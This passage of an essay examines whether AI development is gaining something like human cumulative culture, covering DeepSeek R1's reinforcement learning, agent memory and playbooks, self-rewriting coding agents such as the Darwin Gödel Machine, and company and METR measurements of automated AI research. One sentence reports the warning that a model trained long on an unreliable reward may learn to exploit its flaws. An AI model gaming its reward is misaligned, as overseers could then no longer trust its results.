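If four answers earn 1 for being right and the other twelve earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

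Gradient updates retain much of what the inner loop finds, but only after the outer loop has scored it, so deleting the answers doesn't lose everything. If a right answer included a check, such as putting the result back into the original equation, later answers become slightly more likely to include one too. An ape that learns to avoid a berry, by contrast, can't pass this on through its genes. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and it re-examined its own steps more often, although nobody had shown it how.

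Guo and colleagues also report that performance and answer length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length after 8,200 updates. Giving the inner loop more room can therefore bring a sudden gain in capability. This gain didn't open a gap between the two loops, because the outer loop was soon scoring the longer answers too.

The scoring is crude, though, because R1-Zero's rewards depend only on whether the final answer is right and whether the response follows a required format. Up to 33.6 million tokens receive about a thousand yes-or-no verdicts, whereas pretraining checks a prediction at every token. DeepSeek deliberately put no constraints on the reasoning before the answer, hoping the model would find methods that people wouldn't have shown it. In this respect, reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection than pretraining is. It is also closer to the unsupervised process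 in Pope's list than he expected a sane developer to go. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek added a harmlessness reward that covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

On Pope's account, our ancestors had a high ratio and low retention just before culture took off. If developers lengthen runs from thousands of tokens to billions, and most of what each run works out is lost, they will build up the kind of reserve that he says AI development lacks. Notes, or any other way for one run to pass something to the next outside the weights, could then release that reserve.

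### An earlier experiment with two loops

Pope based his forecast about resources partly on *meta-learning*, a field in which researchers built explicit inner loops. In one method, MAML, the inner loop makes a few gradient updates on a new task, such as telling five breeds of dog apart from one photograph of each. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights so that a few updates will work better next time. Pope estimated that the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer loop.

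*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) examined whether the inner loop was learning much. Freezing most of the network during the inner updates made little difference, because the starting weights already picked out the useful features of an image. A simplified method called ANIL changes only the last layer for each new task and does about as well as MAML. Pope took this as a sign that inner loops that take a lot of compute aren't worth having.

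Later work qualified that finding. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a method that adapts the earlier layers instead, did better than both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks came from a different kind of data. Learning in the inner loop apparently matters more when conditions change, the situation that worries Soares. But these experiments used small image classifiers with inner loops of a few steps, so they are weak evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens. DeepSeek used much longer inner loops because they improved the results.

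### What reusing old computation would gain

On Byrnes's comparison, the loss to worry about is the one that occurs when a company starts a new model from random weights. Pope's reason for calling this loss small was the fast growth in computing power from one leading model to the next, and a short formula shows how much depends on it. If every model uses k times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier runs together amount to

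1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + … = 1/(k − 1)

of the newest run. With k = 5 that is 25 per cent, so even perfect reuse of everything that came before would only be like making the newest run a quarter longer. With k = 1.2, however, the earlier runs add up to five times the newest one. Pope's argument needs fast growth to continue.

OpenAI's models fitted the assumption for several years. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the increase in pretraining computation at about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. By those figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 together used about 10 per cent as much pretraining computation as GPT-4.5.

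In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimated that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pretraining GPT-5 would have required 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations if the earlier trend had continued.

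If GPT-5 used 500 units, half as much as GPT-4.5, then the earlier models' 1,101 units are 2.2 times that, and perfect reuse would have more than tripled the computation available to GPT-5. Pope's assumption failed in this case, but a factor of three is far smaller than the factor of 100,000 he attributes to culture. Epoch AI also expected the drop to be temporary.

Spending on research as a whole gives a steadier series. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, which makes k = 1.8. If spending had always grown at that rate, the total for all earlier years would be 125 per cent of the latest year's spending. OpenAI's total computing budget has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the commitment for 2026 at roughly $50 billion, about triple the 2025 figure, and with k = 3 the total for earlier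 years falls to 50 per cent. Both percentages are probably too high for computation itself, because a dollar buys more of it each year as chips improve.

Pope's other assumption, that experiments use little computing power compared with the final run, seems to be wrong for more recent models. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of research computing, both in its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 cloud spending and in a later comparison with the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

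If the final run takes a fifth of the total computation, recovering all the rest would give it at most five times as much. Much of the rest isn't lost, because failed experiments teach engineers what to avoid. Other companies can also learn from published results, but they still need their own experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Z.ai, which it calls Zhipu AI, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Pope's conclusion holds even though he underestimated the waste. However, these figures exclude what models work out while serving customers, much of which is lost when a conversation ends.

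### Inheritance between models

Companies sometimes start training from an existing model's weights instead of random ones. DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company spent about $6 million on V3-Base and then $294,000 on training R1. The new training added about 5 per cent to the cost. Copying the weights passed on everything V3-Base had learned, including its errors, whereas Pope assumed that culture passes on one part in 10,000.

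A company that changes a model's design usually can't copy the old weights, but it can still use distillation to pass on some of what the old model learned. More broadly, developers train models on *synthetic data*, which is text that a model wrote. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's reasoning, and they did better than the standard versions of the same models.

Imitation alone soon reaches a limit, because a student that copies its teacher perfectly is only as good as the teacher. Developers can go further by choosing what to pass on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 write many candidate answers and kept the best. These answers and other material made up about 800,000 examples for the next stage of training.

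Suppose the partly trained model solves a problem once in ten attempts. It then has an 81 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If the next version trains only on correct solutions, it may reliably solve problems that its predecessor solved by luck, and reinforcement learning can then improve it again. Repeating this over many models would meet all four of Mesoudi and Thornton's conditions for cumulative culture. But it works only where something can tell good answers from bad ones. Guo and colleagues warn that a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that a model trained for long on an unreliable reward may learn to exploit the reward's flaws.

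Models also inherit from each other by accident. DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3-Base's pretraining, but Guo and colleagues noticed that some of the web pages used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have learned from a competitor's models. A model trained on another model's outputs may even pick up traits that nobody intended to pass on.

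By contrast, Microsoft AI used no model-written text in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove any already in its sources. A company can therefore still build a reasoning model without this kind of inheritance in pretraining. But the model did learn from books, academic papers and news, which hold a large share of what people have worked out over the centuries.

This inherited human knowledge may be the best support for Pope's premise. Our ancestors went from having almost no accumulated knowledge to having some, while a language model gets trillions of tokens of human knowledge in its first training run. Pope grants that AI systems that keep refining their own training data would resemble human culture more closely than other forms of AI progress. But he doesn't think much learning is being lost that they could start to preserve, and he expects them to stall in any new field until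 they gather new data from it. Byrnes thinks Pope overstates the need for new data, because hundreds of thousands of published papers already contain results that nobody has analysed properly.

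## In-context learning, memory and tools

*In-context learning* is a model's improvement at a task from material in its current input, with no change to its weights. Suppose a user types that a blick is 7 cups and a trog is 3 blicks, then asks how many cups make 2 trogs. The model never met these measures in training, but it can still answer 42:

1. The chat software sends the model the whole conversation so far, split into tokens.
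2. The model runs the same calculations on every token, drawing on the tokens before it. The numbers it computes for "trog" in the question therefore reflect the definition a line earlier.
3. From these numbers the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text.
4. The model repeats this on the slightly longer text until the answer is complete.

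If the user now asks about 5 trogs, the software sends the earlier exchange along with the new question, so the model's input still includes the definitions. In a new conversation, the software sends only the new question, without the definitions. The company may use the first conversation to train a later model, but that training is part of the outer loop and may happen months afterward.

Kulveit proposed a test of this in his 2023 reply to Pope. A user explains something new to GPT-4, or gets it to derive something new, then opens another chat to see whether it still knows. A person would still know, but GPT-4 would not. Kulveit took this as a sign that AI systems learn very inefficiently, and that Pope was wrong to think they didn't have a large amount of lost learning that could be recovered.

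Developers have since given many systems a memory. An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps, for example by running programs and editing files. The software around the model, its *harness*, carries out these actions and controls what goes into the model's input. A harness can save the line "a trog is 21 cups" to a file and add it to the input of later conversations.

*SCLATE* (2026) tested ten combinations of harness and memory system on ten models over 30 simulated workdays. Every combination with a memory system did better than the same harness without one, but no memory system was best for every model. One model recovered working rules from earlier sessions even without a memory system, by using a tool that the others rarely used. *SCLATE* also includes a test much like Kulveit's, in which the agent is shut down between sessions and must answer questions in the last session about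 facts from earlier ones. A 2026 agent can pass such a test if its harness saved the right fact and retrieves it.

Passing shows only that the system can look something up. Byrnes had argued in the comments on Pope's post that learning stored in weights can do things that text in a *context window* (the most text a model can take in at once) can't. He wrote that nothing you could show a person in ten minutes would give them a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch. Another commenter replied that developers can usually turn the results of long reasoning into training data fairly easily. That is a good answer for developers, but an agent working in a customer's office can't retrain itself. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes retrieving a fact from learning, and argues that current agents can't reliably improve with experience over long deployments.

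### Generating, selecting and building on ideas

Lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, and they will come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. Byrnes uses this example in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* to explain *autonomous learning*, the open-ended growth of knowledge by a learner that generates, selects and builds on its own ideas without new teaching from outside. He breaks it into three ingredients:

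1. The learner generates ideas and passes them on.
2. It selects the good ones.
3. It builds new ideas on the ones it has kept, without limit.

Byrnes thinks Pope explains only the first ingredient. People pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals, and language models do too. An AI system with only this ingredient can be useful as long as people do the selecting, but without human selection, nonsense piles up. Byrnes thinks a system with all three could go as far beyond present knowledge as present knowledge is beyond that of ancient Egypt.

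Learners can select ideas by experiment, which brings in new evidence, or by *discernment*, an internal sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with everything they know. Natural selection works only by experiment. Mathematicians built mathematics mostly by discernment, long before programs such as Lean could check a formal proof. With Lean, an AI system can generate proofs and keep the ones that pass, but no program can check a military strategy or a business plan in the same way.

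Byrnes partly accepts the objection that such fields hardly progress anyway, except when armies lose wars and companies go bankrupt. But people need discernment even to do experiments, because they must decide which measurements are worth making and what the results mean. He points out that some scientists make far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of measurement.

Pope answered that autonomous learning needs only a learner that is better at judging its outputs than at producing them. It can then produce many outputs, score them, and train on the best. For example, if 30 per cent of a model's contract summaries are good, and it approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones, about 66 per cent of the approved summaries will be good. If the model learns to write summaries like these and repeats the process, the share of approved summaries that are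 good could reach 90 per cent in the next round.

The share of good summaries reaches 90 per cent only if the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge wrongly accepts the same kinds of bad summary every time, they all survive the second round too, and the share stays at 66 per cent. Pope accepted that such learning stops at the limit of the learner's judgement, but thought judgement might improve along with the outputs. Byrnes replied that human judgement does improve, since people who spend years on mathematics get better at telling which ideas are plausible and important, even though nobody gives them the answers. Both agree that a good judge makes autonomous learning possible, but it remains open whether AI systems can improve their own judgement without outside correction.

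In January 2025 Byrnes claimed that no publicly available model had all three ingredients to any significant degree. He didn't deny that models could tell a plausible idea from an implausible one, but he thought they lacked a way to make such judgements last. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and the next edition of a textbook leaves out what scientists have refuted. A model could build on its judgements only within a context window or during training. Byrnes also warned that his claim might soon be out of date.

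### Playbooks and skill libraries

Within a year, researchers had built agents that choose which lessons to keep and store them outside the weights. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a method, ACE, in which an agent keeps a *playbook*, a growing list of short entries about strategies and common mistakes. One copy of a model attempts a task, a second works out what went right or wrong, and a third drafts new entries. Ordinary software adds the entries and removes duplicates. Each entry has counters for how often it has helped or misled the agent.

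AppWorld tests agents on chores in simulated apps such as email. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4 per cent when the agent could check its practice tasks against correct answers. Without the answers, the score still reached 57.2 per cent, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. This is already a small case of the cumulative selection that Byrnes had found missing.

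The selection depended on experiment, though. One test involved labelling items in financial documents, where a wrong label causes no error message. An agent that updated its playbook without access to the correct answers saw its score fall from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent. On a test of financial calculations, also without the correct answers, its score rose from 67.5 to 78.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can degrade a playbook when feedback is poor. This supports Byrnes, since the model's own discernment wasn't good enough to keep bad entries out.

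Most of ACE's gain on AppWorld came from the first pass through the practice tasks, which brought the score to 56.8 per cent. Repeating the tasks up to five times added only 2.6 points, perhaps because there is only so much to learn from a fixed set of apps.

A written memory can also fail abruptly. With an earlier method, the model rewrote its whole memory after each task. One rewrite cut the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the agent's score fell from 66.7 per cent to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had scored with no memory. ACE avoids this by adding and editing single entries.

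Any model can read a playbook, at least in principle. ACE improved several other models too, but each built its own playbook. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) did transfer written material from stronger models to weaker ones, and reports 4 to 7 per cent less performance loss than earlier methods, so some of the benefit is still lost in the transfer.

Other agents keep a library of skills, reusable instructions for particular kinds of work. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave an agent twelve rounds of code repair and accepted a new skill only if it passed tests. A skill from one kind of repair could still make the agent worse at another. When the agent retrieved skills only for the kind of task that had produced them, its average score was 0.055 higher than with a memory it never updated, and 0.063 higher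 than with one shared library. The agent therefore scored slightly lower with the shared library, which kept growing, than with the memory it never updated.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments, the later ones building on experience from the earlier ones. The models' weights stayed fixed, but their harnesses stored notes and skills. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5 model, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks.

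The scores alone can't show how hard sustained learning is, although the paper presents them as a sign of it. An agent has to pass each assignment before it can try the next. If it learned nothing and always had a 75 per cent chance of passing, it would pass 46 per cent of all assignments and finish 24 per cent of tasks, very close to the actual result. Measuring learning requires comparing the same agent with and without what it had saved. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) sets out to do this for machine-learning research, measuring how an agent's saved state affects where it starts, what it tries and how well it finally does.

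### What a note leaves out

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of what an agent has learned survives in a note to its successor. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game the screen showed two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent had to discover that two of the lamps showed the right dial settings. Each life earned a score from 0 to 5. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and a model that had read them nearly always won.

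Liu compared a single agent that remembered everything across eight lives with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. The chain learned more slowly with all six models, and after eight generations it had usually got about as far as the single agent had after four lives. The chain lost between 19 and 48 per cent of what the single agent gained from experience, depending on the model.

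Further experiments located the loss. The scores below are for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in the later lives of the ten games where its chains lost the most.

| What each new life started with | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| The same agent's own memory | 4.24 |

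Replacing the agent did no harm, since a new agent with the full record did as well as the one that had lived through it. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. If one agent noted a correct rule, the next note still had it 89 per cent of the time, but a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 per cent of the time. Liu explains that some rules take several lives to work out. Until then, the agents have only odd observations, which they leave out of their notes because nothing yet shows that they matter. Asking the agents to record their evidence or keep a list of open questions made little difference.

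People face the same problem when they pass on what they know. Liu's design follows an earlier experiment with human players, in which chains of people leaving messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. That experiment used different games, so it doesn't show that people write better notes. People have to pass on what they know because they die, but an AI company can avoid much of the loss by keeping the full record and letting each new agent read it.

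### Agents that rewrite their own code

A note changes what an agent knows. Some agents also change the tools they work with. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhang and Hu) started with one simple coding agent, made up of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent's task was to improve its own harness.

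In each round, a program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analyses the record of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The program tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, but this system uses a test instead of a proof.

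After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix bugs in real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to attempt a task several times and choose the best result. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their own parents, so a program that kept only the current leader would not have produced it.

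When the original agent made all the changes instead of its descendants, the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that better agents were better at finding further improvements, which is close to Byrnes's third ingredient. A run took about two weeks, and it isn't known whether the gains would have continued past 80 rounds. The underlying model's weights never changed, so its ability probably limited the gains.

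Other models also scored higher with the inherited code, though the gains varied a good deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model, scored 19.0 per cent with the original harness and 59.5 per cent with the improved one. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 23.0 and 33.0 per cent.

People still wrote the rule for choosing parents and the tests that defined improvement, and the agents couldn't edit either. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two more successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the record of whole lines of descent to guide its search, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools while working on a task.

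### Generations of learners

The closest laboratory model of human culture uses much simpler learners. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train small networks to guess a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in the right order, or find a short route between cities. Each generation could watch the one before it but couldn't copy its weights or memory.

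In one version of the experiment, the weights stayed fixed and the agents learned only in context. Each agent began with a blank memory and had several trials. With four trials, it could see its predecessor all the time in the first, two thirds of the time in the second, a third in the third, and never in the last. It therefore had to perform the last trial alone, and the next generation watched that trial. On the digit and grid tasks, later generations did better than a single agent with as much experience as all the generations together.

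The agents had learned how to learn from others by watching a demonstrator that made mistakes. On the digit task, agents whose demonstrator was too accurate relied on it and explored too little to improve on what they saw, while agents whose demonstrator was too erratic never learned to make good use of others.

In another version, every generation trained a new network from random weights. On the digit task, one round of inheritance was enough to beat a single network trained for as long as five generations. Networks trained for a long time tend to get stuck in patterns they learned early, which a new network doesn't have. So the death of the learner, which Pope counts purely as a loss, had a benefit here. Resetting part of a network helped for the same reason, and combining the two worked best.

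The gains were limited because the digit sequences were at most 24 long and any set of cities has a shortest route. New networks trained on the route task made most of their progress in the first two generations. On the grid task, a program picked the best performer for the next generation to watch, while on the digit task the learners could see the whole previous generation and had to work out which ones to follow. All the learners on a task had the same design, so the experiment doesn't show whether different kinds of network could learn from each other.

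Researchers have since put language models into similar populations. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed some of them to newcomers, including agents that couldn't have built these languages alone, much as in the bumblebee experiment. *GlossoGen* argues that current models have the foundations for cumulative culture. This is plausible, but passing on an invention is only one step in cumulative culture.

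*TerraLingua* (2026) followed agents in a simulated environment as they made things, extended each other's work and set up rules to govern themselves. Under some conditions the agents kept building on earlier creations over long periods, and under others their societies collapsed or stopped developing. Besides intelligence and creativity, the agents needed pressure from their environment, limits on what each could do, and lasting objects they could share. As in Henrich's model of Tasmania, individuals with the same abilities could accumulate culture or fail to, depending on their circumstances.

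It is hard to tell what drives change in such populations. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment in which language models played a giving game for ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation grew among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those based on GPT-4o. Successful strategies may have spread because they earned more, or each model may have drifted towards what it tends to write. To separate these explanations, the market study added a comparison group without selection.

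### Which of these count as cumulative culture

Four of these systems are different enough to show what the definition demands.

| System | What it keeps | What selects | Course of the gains | Use by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Written entries | The model, guided by results | Mostly in the first pass | Possible in principle, untested for ACE |
| Liu's chains | A 300-character note | The agent writing the note | Still rising after eight generations | Not part of the experiment |
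| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code | Programming tests | Still useful after 80 rounds, limit unknown | Yes, with unequal benefit |
| Cook and colleagues' networks | Behaviour that others watch | A program or the learners themselves | Limited by the task | Only networks of the same design |

Cook and colleagues' networks meet Mesoudi and Thornton's four conditions. Like the homing pigeons, they are separate learners that follow one another and improve on what they observe.

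Liu's chains also qualify, because each agent learned from another's note and the average scores kept rising. But they fail the stricter requirement of exceeding what an individual could achieve alone, since one agent with eight lives did better than eight agents with one life each.

For ACE, the result depends on what counts as an individual. If each run of the model is a separate learner, later runs pick up what earlier runs discovered. If the model and its playbook together are one learner, that learner is using its own notes. The second description fits better as long as the playbook stays with one agent. It also fits commercial agents whose notes are available to only one customer.

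The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to cultural accumulation, because its archive holds many different agents and new ones build on what their ancestors invented. But a new agent copies its parent's entire code, which is more like inheriting genes than learning from a neighbour. Two branches can't combine their inventions unless one happens to reinvent what the other found, whereas people borrow from many sources at once.

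None of these experiments shows the open-ended accumulation that Morgan and Feldman consider distinctive of humans. Byrnes's claim of January 2025 therefore needs only a partial correction. AI systems can now select what they learn and build on it outside their weights, but so far they do this well mainly where a test shows what works. The results are a bigger problem for Pope's fourth premise, which assumes that AI development has no lost learning that a new channel could make available. Code that agents wrote while using Claude 3.5 Sonnet tripled a later model's score without further training of either model, so some of what one model generation works out can now pass to the next without going through the weights.

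## AI systems that do AI research

Agents that improve their own tools do a small part of an AI researcher's job, and AI companies now give their models much larger parts of it. Pope allowed for this in his 2023 reply, naming two ways AI progress could become very fast for reasons specific to AI.

In automated research, AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. Pope expected "a sharp upwards kink" in progress around the time they began contributing more than people. In automated data gathering, AI systems look for new training data that would give them useful abilities. For instance, a system meant to improve at bioengineering might run and analyse experiments far faster than human scientists, then train on the results.

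### Whether either would resemble the human leap

Pope admits that both processes are a little like culture, because what one generation produces helps train the next. But he expects a smaller and less abrupt rise in capabilities than culture caused, because culture preserved learning that used to be lost with each generation, and he sees no comparable loss in AI development. He also thinks developers can test both processes on current systems and study the risks as they go.

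He also expects the gains to be narrower. He attributes the breadth of human ability to culture, so he thinks an AI system should become more general only as its training data become broader. A system trained on thousands of new chemistry experiments would get better at chemistry but no better at diplomacy.

Mowshowitz thought the resemblance was much closer than this. He wrote that AI systems that do AI research are like people working out how to train other people, and that AI systems that gather training data are like parents and teachers preparing lessons for children. Pope attributes the human leap to these same activities. Mowshowitz also asked why the speedup would be small. He expected research to go orders of magnitude faster if an AI system could do a human researcher's job at machine speed and in many copies.

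He conceded that AI systems would probably take over research jobs gradually, but thought the whole change would take only years. He considered this sharp enough, since the information age had lasted decades, the industrial age centuries and the farming age millennia. As for generality, he pointed out that people have repeatedly gained an ability, run into some other obstacle and used the new ability to get past it. He saw no reason for AI systems to do otherwise.

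This dispute is partly about what counts as a leap. Pope compares AI progress with a factor of 100,000. A tenfold speedup would be mild by that standard, but it would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. Pope's argument about generality applies better to data gathering than to research. New chemistry data may help only with chemistry, but a training method that needs half as many examples helps with chemistry, law and diplomacy.

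### Breeding cleverer humans

Byrnes rejects the comparison with culture for a different reason. A reader commenting on his 2025 review of the debate thought he was worried about AI systems doing AI research, and he replied that he meant something else. He compares the genome to programmers' code, so AI systems that use today's researchers' methods to build better AI systems correspond to early humans making their descendants more intelligent through selective breeding or biotechnology.

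Byrnes says that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, and without anyone from outside giving them better lessons. Today's language models improve because people give them more layers, new data and new training methods. He therefore treats autonomous learning and automated research as separate developments. A model that can't remember anything from one day to the next might still design an excellent successor, while another might spend ten years teaching itself mathematics without changing its own design.

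If Byrnes is right, automated research could make AI progress extremely fast without repeating the human leap or counting against Pope's account of human history. But we could then take no reassurance from that history. No species has ever redesigned its own successors, so we can't infer from the past whether such a process would speed up, settle into a steady pace or run out of ideas. Pope largely agrees, writing that humans have never been able to change their own architecture and recommending that we judge automated research by evidence from AI development.

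A company could automate nearly all of its research without its models acquiring anything like culture. The usual measures of automation capture how much of the work AI systems do, but not how much those systems learn from one another.

In practice, culture and breeding probably can't stay separate in AI research. A company's agents write code, notes and reports that other agents use while the weights stay the same, which resembles culture. The company then uses that code to train a new model, which resembles breeding. The new model can start from the old model's code and add to it faster. Henrich described a similar loop between culture and genes, but in that loop natural selection changed the brains over thousands of generations.

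### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

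The models are strongest when someone else has set the goal. In one test, Anthropic gives a model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that such figures depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so nobody should expect real training runs to speed up as much.

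Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in its records when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64 per cent of the time.

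But the person had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 others where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that scored 64 per cent on the first kind and 20 per cent on the second would win 42 per cent of the time on an equal mix. This is some evidence that the models have what Byrnes calls discernment, though less than an experienced researcher has.

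OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. In September OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

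OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks. Output in every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each, but they had much more computing power, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone.

Anthropic published a broader measure later in September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. Claude leads a task, on this measure, when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI collaborated with people or led in more than 90 per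 cent of the work, and Claude did none of the work without people. Anthropic built the measure from internal records, including Slack messages.

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. The company mentions in passing that attendance has fallen this year and that one team has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee similarly described the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other as lost chances for collaboration. These changes bear directly on culture because people used to pick up a good deal of know-how this way, and some of it may now go into agents' records instead. Neither company says whether its researchers know less as a result.

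### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic itself refers to *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit the whole. If a project takes ten weeks, eight of coding and two of deciding what to do, and agents make the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if coding took no time, the two weeks of deciding would remain, so the project could never be more than five times as fast.

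Anthropic's engineers already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and the models help staff come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. People still choose which problems to work on, and a sceptic might conclude that progress depends on choosing the right ones. Anthropic answers that brilliant new ideas arrive years apart in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

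Research on culture gives that answer some support. In the experiment with the weighted wheel, people made progress without understanding why, but they could measure the wheel's speed after every attempt. AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works at full scale until they have paid for a very large training run.

### Measurements of the overall pace

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

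The newest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR (2026) had already reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. Anthropic then let it study internal data, including results from unreleased models, from mid-August to late October. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the August report had, overall, understated the acceleration.

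Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR put the acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

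METR's result and Anthropic's August statement sound contradictory, but they measure different things. METR compared the present with the past, while Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI added 0.72. Without that, the pace would have been about 1.18, so the increased use of AI made research about 1.6 times as fast. (Any help that AI was already giving in October 2025 would come on top.)

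A figure of 1.6 also fits the staff's estimates better than it seems. If AI makes half of all research work four times as fast and the other half no faster, work that used to take 100 days takes 62.5, which is 1.6 times as fast. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Even if that were true of half the work, the whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

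METR's evidence is better than the companies' counts of code because it concerns what the models can do. But outsiders can hardly check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

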